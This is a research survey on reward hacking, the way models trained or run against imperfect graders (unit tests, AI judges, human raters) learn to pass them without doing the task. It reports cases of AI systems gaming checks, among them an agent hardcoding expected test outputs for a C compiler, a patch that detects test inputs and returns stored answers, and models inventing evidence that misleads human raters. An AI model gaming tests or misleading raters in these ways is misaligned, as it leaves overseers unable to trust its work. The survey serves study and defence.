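The 2022 paper had no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scoring model and K is the KL the developer allows, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit set by the data by only a little over a tenth. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings little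 benefit and risks making outputs worse. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve, but the rule closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

### Qualities the score leaves out

A score can also cause harm by leaving out things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes and an AI system that maximises a score based on only some of them. Because resources are limited, the system can eventually raise the measured attributes only by reducing the others.

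Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but score only the first two. The total value is the sum of the four attributes. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose all four start at 5. Maximising the score drives variety and well-being to zero and raises the other two to 7.1 each. The score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

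Here the loss stops when the neglected attributes reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit under two conditions. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad, which is typically true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, maximising any fixed score that omits an attribute eventually leads to harm, whatever method the system uses. The result doesn't apply if the system can hold the unmeasured attributes constant. People can also avoid the harm by updating the score often enough, provided the system moves slowly and doesn't waste resources.

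Training reduced errors on the coding prompt, where the model gives up nothing of value by passing more often. The theorem is more relevant when passing means giving up something the check does not measure. For instance, a model rewarded only for passing tests may write code that nobody can maintain.

### When a score is safe to maximise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask whether a simplified score could be safe under any amount of optimization. They call a score unhackable if no way of behaving scores higher than another while serving the true goal less well.

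Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleans one room, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten scores only 0.9 but cleans 1.9 rooms on average.

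Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random mixture of actions is available, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviors exactly as the true goal does, or if either the score or the goal gives every behavior the same value. They also prove that useful unhackable scores always exist when the list of permitted behaviors is finite. Language models choose their outputs at random, so the first result applies to them, and almost any imperfect check on them is hackable.

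A check is hackable if some change to the model would raise its score on the check while making its answers worse. The definition requires only that such a change exists, and Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The check in the one-prompt example is hackable, since it would score a model that is always wrong and always passes higher than one that is right 60% of the time, but filtering with it still improved the model.

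### Why a trained model need not seek reward

The reweighting formula contains only the base model's probability for each output and the check's score, not what the model wants or believes. If one output passes because of a habit and another because the model reasoned about its grader, training multiplies both outputs' probabilities by the same factor.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a broader version of this point in 2022. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained model need not represent reward or care about it. Suppose people reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that earn the reward, which are about finding and lifting rubbish. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason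 to press it.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce models that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about it as such. Selection for reward also favours everything that reliably accompanies reward during training, including an interest in the task itself.

Others dispute how widely Turner's argument applies. The forum thread *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that search possible actions for the one with the highest predicted reward, as some game-playing programs do. Turner's argument concerns methods that adjust a model's parameters after each score, which is how developers usually train language models.

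Turner has since given up one of his supporting arguments, which assumed that a model would learn its task long before it learned what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about them can occur early and training can strengthen them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that pursues the reward signal for its own sake. He agrees that models often find unintended ways to pass, such as storing the answers to tests, but he considers that a separate behavior.

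## Experiments with deliberately faulty graders

Several research groups have added known faults to an accurate grader, trained models against the faulty version, and measured the models' true accuracy with the original. Random faults mostly slow training. Faults that follow a rule can be harmless or can leave a model unable to do the task at all.

### Why random faults scale the learning signal

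Suppose a grader accepts each correct output with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and each wrong output with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). Youden's index is the difference, J = TPR − FPR. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts outputs at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

GRPO scores each attempt relative to the average of its group. If a share c of the attempts is correct, the expected average is c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR, which equals FPR + J × c. Subtracting this average gives the expected boost for each kind of attempt:

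- correct attempt: TPR − FPR − J × c = J × (1 − c)
- wrong attempt: FPR − FPR − J × c = −J × c

A perfect grader would give correct attempts a boost of 1 − c and incorrect attempts −c, so random faults multiply the signal by J. For example, if TPR is 0.9, FPR is 0.2 and half the attempts are correct, J is 0.7 and the expected boosts are +0.35 and −0.35 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

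Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to predict how the share p of wrong answers to a prompt changes during training. In the simplest case,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, however noisy the grader. If J is zero, they stay about as common as before, and if J is negative, they take over. Noise with a positive J affects only the rate of learning, and at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as long.

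To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the grader's verdicts. They measured what share of 594 other problems it solved at the first attempt, averaging five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

| J | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Problems solved after training |
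|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The two rows with J at 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong outputs does more damage than rejecting correct ones. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with the clean one.

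Models trained with a randomly faulty grader would not catch up with those trained with a correct one if training included a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its base model. With random faults, a correct output's expected score exceeds a wrong one's by J instead of 1, so the factor exp(1/β) in the reweighting formula becomes exp(J/β). If exp(1/β) is 100 and J is 0.5, the factor drops to 10. A model that starts at 60% correct then ends at 93.8% instead of 99.3%, however long it trains. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for GRPO in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. In their experiments, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points depending on the model, though Gupta and Joshi note that part of the loss may come from leaving out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update.

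### How much random noise models tolerate

Some models learn well from very noisy graders. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped the grader's verdicts for a random share of them, so that every wrong attempt at those problems earned a reward and every correct one earned nothing. With 40% of problems flipped, J is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for training with a clean grader. With 50% flipped, J is zero, and training failed.

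Other models tolerate far fewer grading errors. When Lv and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the grader's verdicts reversed on 30% of questions, its accuracy fell to zero. The grader still accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones (J = 0.4), so the errors should only have slowed training. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped checking answers and rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, but later declined as the model kept re-examining finished work until it ran out of space. Training seems to have drawn out abilities the model already had, which is possible even with a bad grader.

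The Qwen models' training data may also have included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with purely random rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Results for Qwen models on this benchmark may therefore overstate how well training works despite noisy rewards.

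Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in code. They trained Qwen3 8B on the short Python exercises of MBPP and sometimes inverted the results for a whole group of attempts at one exercise. The model's score, roughly the share of unit tests its programs pass, stayed within 1 point of its score with clean training when they inverted up to 20% of groups. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and much lower at 40% and above. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting. At 20%, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

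Training also suffered less when errors affected whole groups of attempts than when they affected individual attempts. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of 10% of whole groups, the best score was 0.891, against 0.900 for clean training. When they inverted the results of 10% of individual attempts, it was 0.864. Inverting a whole group reverses the ranking of its attempts, but most groups are left intact, so training still moves in the correct direction on average. Inverting individual results scrambles the ranking within a group. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

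Plesner and colleagues then replaced the test runner with an AI judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The model's score reached 0.871 when it was trained against a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, even as the judge's ratings rose. Unlike the random flips, a judge's errors can depend on what the model writes, so the model can learn to cause them.

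### Faults that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random faults with faults that follow a rule. The models' task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer exactly, so the researchers could track true accuracy throughout training. They mainly used two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and trained each for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

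Each run used a grader with one fault. Some graders flipped verdicts at random. Some rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting formulas, and others accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Others accepted every correct answer, plus any output that contained a chosen word. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
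|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

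Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random faults and rejections of correct answers caused delay, in which accuracy rises more slowly but usually ends near the level reached with a faultless grader. Even a grader that rejected every answer written in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repeated words.

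Training plateaued with both the tolerant grader and the one that accepted "Certainly". Under the tolerant grader, the model soon learned to get close to the right answer, and by about step 50 the grader was accepting nearly everything. In terms of J, both the true-positive and false-positive rates had reached 1. When every attempt in a group earns the same score, subtracting the average leaves zero, so learning stops. Under the grader that accepted "Certainly", the model learned to open with "Certainly!" and then do mostly sound arithmetic.

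Training collapsed when the grader passed every output containing the word "python". The models began writing Python-like code and making up the number it would have printed. Ordinary working passed only when it was right, so training favoured the fake code and the models lost their ability to do arithmetic. Qwen finished far below its starting accuracy, which filtering alone cannot cause if the grader accepts every correct answer. This happened even though J never went below zero. The rule that a positive J leads to learning assumes that all wrong outputs have the same chance of passing, but here the wrong outputs containing "python" always passed.

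The same fault can be harmless to a different model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the grader had no fault. The fault also did less harm when it was less reliable. When the word worked only half the time, neither of the two main models exploited it, probably because a wrong answer containing the word then scored 0.5 on average, less than a model scores by doing the sums once it gets more than half of them right. When the word worked 80% of the time, training slowed substantially but did not fully collapse.

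Egashira and colleagues found that a grader that accepted wrong answers only above the right one, or only below it, led to worse results than a grader that accepted them on both sides, especially for OLMo. If the right answer were 100 and the tolerance 10%, the two-sided grader would accept anything from 90 to 110, while a one-sided grader might accept only 100 to 110. The one-sided grader accepts fewer wrong answers at the start, but it probably does more harm because its errors push the model steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

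### Predicting the outcome from the trigger

Egashira and colleagues looked for measurements, taken before training, that would separate harmless triggers from ruinous ones. They settled on two.

The first is how often the base model already produces the trigger. The second, conditional advantage, measures whether outputs containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than the model's other attempts. Researchers calculate it in three steps:

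1. Score several attempts at each problem with the accurate grader, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. Subtract the average score for that problem from each attempt's score and divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.
3. Average the results over all the attempts that contain the trigger.

Suppose one of four attempts at a problem is correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct attempt and one wrong attempt has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a phrase that appears only in two wrong attempts has one of −0.58.

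The researchers measured how often three-word phrases appeared in 10,240 outputs from the base model and kept the phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, using a grader that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of the cases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy in training |
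|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage are part of sound working, such as "add 776.7711 to the result". Training made them universal, and accuracy plateaued. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common. It disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly, before training could reinforce it, so the model never exploited the fault.

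In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. This is useful shorthand, but the damage did not rise steadily with the product across the four cases. The product for "reason step by" was half that for "to the result", yet the damage was far greater. Egashira and colleagues treat advantage and frequency as separate factors. The sign of the conditional advantage indicates whether exploitation would lead to a plateau or a collapse, and a harmful trigger must also be common enough to spread before correct answers crowd it out. Single words followed this pattern less consistently than phrases. The method also requires researchers to know the trigger in advance and to have an accurate grader for comparison, so it cannot reveal an unknown blind spot.

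A grader's average error rate before training does not predict the outcome either. Qwen lost only 3.4 points when trained with a grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. Training with the "python" grader destroyed the model, although that grader's J was close to 1 and it made very few errors at the start, when the models rarely wrote the word. A developer choosing between the two by initial error rate or J would have picked the "python" grader.

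### How far the results generalise

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of outcome depends on the structure of a grader's errors, and how severe it is depends on the error rate. They find the same split in graders whose faults were not planted deliberately. In one study, an AI judge tended to reward stock opening phrases, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

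The survey also covers consistent errors that a model cannot trigger at will, such as mistakes in an answer key. In one study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. This helps to settle an apparent dispute over whether training on automatically checkable tasks is robust to noisy data. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) challenges the view that it is. Gupta and Joshi argue that the studies that found it robust mostly flipped verdicts at random, while the studies that found otherwise used wrong answers that followed the model's own mistakes.

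The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the trained models exceeded 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated their main experiment on OLMo3-32B, but they still used a single arithmetic task. A more capable model may find triggers that these models never produced. However, a single magic word is unusually easy to exploit. When the researchers made the grader accept wrong outputs of a certain length instead, most models struggled to produce that length, and the flaw only delayed training.

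Real graders can also have several faults at once. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" fault with the rule that rejected English, giving the rejection priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely. Gupta and Joshi note that there is a theory of random errors, but not yet one of errors that a model can learn to trigger. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

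## Auditing a real grader for blind spots

Unlike researchers who plant a fault in a grader, developers with a real grader do not know what triggers its faults. But they can measure how often it accepts wrong outputs, and on which tasks, by comparing its verdicts with those of a stronger check.

### The leakiness audit

The audit starts with the base model, before any training against the grader:

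1. Draw the same number of outputs for each task.
2. Score every output with the deployed check and with a held-out check.
3. For each task, calculate the leakiness, which is the share of outputs accepted by the deployed check that the held-out check rejects.
4. Read the disagreements and decide which check was wrong.
5. Repeat the audit on the model's outputs during training.

Suppose a developer draws 16 programs for an exercise. The deployed tests accept ten of them, and the held-out tests reject four of those ten, so the leakiness is 0.4. If the deployed tests accept nothing, the leakiness is undefined. If they accept only four programs and the held-out tests reject none, the measured leakiness is zero, but the true figure could be as high as 0.6 at 95% confidence.

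If the held-out check is right, leakiness is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Filtering doesn't change this share on any given prompt, so leakiness measured before training predicts what share of the later reward on each task will go to wrong outputs, unless the model learns to exploit the check it is trained against.

The audit cannot find errors that both checks accept. Its results also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI judge's detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded grew stronger.

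### Leakiness before training and missed errors after it

Zhang ran this audit on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and then trained models on the exercises. Zhang had fixed the main predictions in advance. The main model was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on 250 exercises. Five runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and five otherwise identical runs rewarded it for passing the extra tests in MBPP+. Each run lasted 400 steps of GRPO with no KL penalty. Zhang then used the larger test suites to score every model on 292 exercises that no model had trained on.

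Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the base model. Leakiness was 15.3% overall, but about two thirds of the exercises showed none. Exercises that were leakier before training tended to have a larger share of their reward later go to programs that failed the extra tests. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. On the 77 leaky exercises, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The correlations for two more models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, were 0.81 and 0.70.

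A developer can therefore find most of the problems with little effort. In Zhang's data, repairing the tests for 18 exercises would remove about half of the disagreements. Outputs from training also revealed leaks in 74 exercises where the first audit had found none because 16 samples were too few to show them.

### Reading the disagreements

A program that fails the stronger check may still be correct. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed 47.6% as wrong. The uncertainty range is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the disagreements cluster on a few exercises. In most of the remaining cases the problem was in the extra tests: they rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise didn't allow, required one of several reasonable conventions, or ran into a time limit. The confirmed share was 68.8% under Zhang's first set of rules and fell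 as Zhang revised them to excuse more programs.

Larger tasks are harder to judge. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. A model proposes a patch (a change to the code), and hidden tests decide whether it earns a reward. They counted an accepted patch as wrong only if two AI models both called it incorrect and a script then showed that it broke something. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 accepted patches from a 9-billion-parameter model were wrong, and another 37.3% remained undecided. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong without seeing the verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12.

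Zhang, Xu and colleagues also checked whether the tests rejected correct fixes, which a leakiness audit doesn't cover. In a training set drawn from SWE-Gym, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved, so a developer who assumes that a zero pass rate means a hard task will often be wrong.

### Evidence for filtering

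Training on the weak tests made Zhang's model look better than it was. It earned 8.37 points more reward than the model trained on the extra tests, but scored 0.20 points lower on unseen exercises. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

The weak tests gave the model many chances to learn to exploit them. In about 12% of the groups that contained an accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only those. If the model had been learning to exploit the tests, the share of reward going to such programs should have grown. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The share was also flat for the Llama model and fell slightly for the deepseek model.

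A flat share could also mean that the models learned their mistakes in the first few training steps. To rule this out, Zhang sampled new programs from the three untrained models on 11 exercises with persistent missed errors, and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' missed errors. The models had made these mistakes before training, and the original tests were too weak to catch them. On the exercise with the most missed errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. A search for code written to cheat the tests found none.

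These results cover small models, short exercises and mild training. Scores on unseen exercises rose by less than 3 points with either set of tests, so exploitation had little chance to develop. Zhang later ran the two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. The longer runs reused the same 250 exercises. A larger model might find tricks that these models could not write.

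Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a larger model, with 9 billion parameters, on longer tasks for 80 steps and wrote new tests for 143 of the tasks. The share of accepted patches that the new tests rejected stayed at about 19% throughout training. But the new tests caught only a quarter of the errors the grader was known to have missed, so errors that both miss could have increased unnoticed.

### Logic puzzles with a reusable shortcut

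Missed errors grew in an experiment reported in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and says which trains are eastbound. The model must find a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The grader checks only that the answer labels the listed trains correctly, so a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter check renames all the trains and cars and tests the same answer again, so that a list of names fails but a genuine rule still passes.

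Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3-7B, one with the original grader and one with the stricter check. For the copy trained with the original grader, the two checks gave similar scores until about step 250. Then the original grader's score kept rising while the stricter check's score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run of each kind, so the exact timing may not be typical.

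Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and on none of the 250 easiest, while GPT-5 used it on only four of the 1,000. GPT-5 mini never used it at its lowest reasoning setting but used it more than 80 times at its highest. They attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, because the models they believed had no such training never used the shortcut. The link is uncertain, since they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models with this kind of training never used the shortcut. A later Olmo model with longer reinforcement learning used it 13 times.

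### Longer programs

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write 30 programs, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each separate feature as often as they liked, while a held-out set tested combinations of the same features. No model was trained. The pressure came from agents repeatedly revising their code to pass the visible tests and, in some setups, from a search program that kept the best-scoring version.

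The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out ones, especially on long programs. For every tenfold increase in program length, the 90th percentile of the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points. Length alone explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Models with better general test scores had smaller gaps.

In one run, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler stored the expected results for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program chose this version over a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out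 ones.

Part of the gap probably exists because making features work together is hard, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could do the work but had lacked feedback. For the C compiler, however, the gap grew by 25 points.

### AI judges and human raters

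Some AI judges fail badly when developers train models against them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, within about 170 steps. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that scores from a judge specially trained to grade mathematics rose well above those from GPT-4o, the reference, after about 450 steps. Scores from a rule-based grader and from the same judge without the special training stayed close to the reference.

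Training worked well with other judges. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training against an AI judge raised the true score to 0.865, about as high as training with the exact grader. In the same setup, training against one deliberately weakened grader lowered the true score from 0.731 to 0.667, while that grader's own score was 0.940. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 12 AI judges and concludes that training is robust to their errors. The clearest failure in that paper was a small model whose answers shrank from 808 tokens (word fragments) to about one.

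Human raters can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long texts and the other to write programs. As stand-ins for human judgment, they used scoring models trained on people's ratings to reward the answers and two simple tests to reward the programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

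After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. In one of the question-answering experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For wrong programs, the share accepted rose by 18.3 points. Both figures come from items that the model got wrong before and after training, so the increases can't be due to the model failing different items.

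These percentages are the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, which differs from leakiness, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Filtering alone can raise these percentages, because it lowers the detection rate. But filtering would normally also make correct answers more common, and here their share hardly rose. Wen and colleagues also found that the trained models invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read, so the models had probably learned to be persuasive. Raters with more time might have caught more errors.

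### What explains the difference?

| Study | Check | Task | Pressure | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | A few unit tests | Short Python exercises | 400 to 800 training steps | No growth in their share of the reward |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Hidden project tests | Bug fixes | 80 training steps | Steady, on tasks with new tests |
| Helff and colleagues | Program that checks labels | Logic puzzles | About 500 training steps | Grew from about step 250 |
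| Zhao and colleagues | Visible tests | Whole programs | Repeated revision, no training | More in longer programs |
| Wen and colleagues | Human raters | Questions and programs | Training against stand-ins for raters | People accepted more wrong outputs |

The type of grader alone doesn't explain the pattern. The logic puzzles and Zhang's experiment both used an ordinary program as the grader, yet the model learned to exploit the one in the logic puzzles. Some AI judges failed while others kept working.

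Training length matters, but it is not enough either, because more training can strengthen a shortcut only if the model has found one. Missed errors did not grow over 800 steps on the Python exercises, while the logic model diverged after 250 steps and some runs against an AI judge collapsed within 170.

Longer tasks seem to allow more missed errors even before training. The short exercises had an overall leakiness of 15.3%, and only about half of the disagreements were real errors. By contrast, at least 26.1% of the accepted bug fixes were wrong. These figures do not show that missed errors grow faster on long tasks, and the only training results for long tasks cover 80 steps.

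A better explanation may be how many tasks one trick works on. Listing the trains by name passes every logic puzzle, and an empty answer may pass an AI judge on any question. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from exercise to exercise, so a wrong program that passes one usually doesn't help on the next. Each time a reusable trick succeeds, training makes it more likely on every task. Nobody has tested this directly by varying how reusable a trick is while keeping the model, task length and training the same. Difficulty probably matters too, since models used the logic shortcut mostly on the puzzles they found hardest to solve without it.

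Among the disagreements an audit finds, a mistake that would pass the grader on hundreds of tasks deserves developers' attention even if the base model rarely makes it.

### Searching for errors that a check would accept

Sampling from the base model finds the errors it already makes. To find others, a developer can ask a second model to attack the check. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The second model had to write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the official fix to see whether they behaved differently.

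On 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 57.8% of the tasks over three runs, so the result depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. An earlier version of the study reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, or 14 tasks, but on three of those the supposed exploit was the official fix.

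Even these figures may overstate the problem, because a patch can behave differently and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker also saw part of the official fix, which a model in training would not see. Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0% without that information.

An attack can find wrong patches that the tests would accept, but models may rarely submit such patches. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan's attacker succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 accepted patches from five of the benchmark's top-scoring models, the audit confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, though it may have missed some.

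Rajan also examined accepted patches that developers had used to train a coding model. Of 873 that differed from the official fix, 19.4% behaved differently on a case described in the bug report, but an AI reviewer judged only 6.9% to be wrong. Other AI reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts. One of the wrong patches detected the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a stored table.

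An auditor can also start from a correct result and add a mistake. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) does this for two benchmarks in which AI agents operate everyday apps and office software. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two, and the grader still passed the run. Repeated actions changed the stored data in 5 of the 16 kinds of task Abrich tested. The grader rejected the repeats in three of those five kinds and accepted them in all six tasks of the other two.

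In 36 WorkArena runs, Abrich filled in a form field that the task had not asked for. The grader passed all 36 when it checked the form once, after submission. Checking after every entry caught some of the extra fields, but not text fields filled in last. Both benchmarks' graders rejected every run in which Abrich left out required work or entered a wrong value. The graders checked for the requested change but did not reliably check for other changes.

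Abrich chose the edits after reading the graders' code, so the results do not measure how often agents make such mistakes. But agents do sometimes repeat a payment request, as they did in 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own records. Three published training methods use tasks that include the dinner payments. A duplicate request earns the same reward as a correct run, so training would neither encourage nor correct the mistake.

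### OpenAI's goblins

A scoring model can also spread a habit that no correctness check would flag. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The models used the creatures in metaphors. A single such metaphor did no harm, and OpenAI was not especially worried at first.

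The number of mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, but they were only part of the cause. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The scoring model meant to encourage the Nerdy style had an unintended preference for these words, giving higher scores to the answers that contained them in 76.2% of the datasets.

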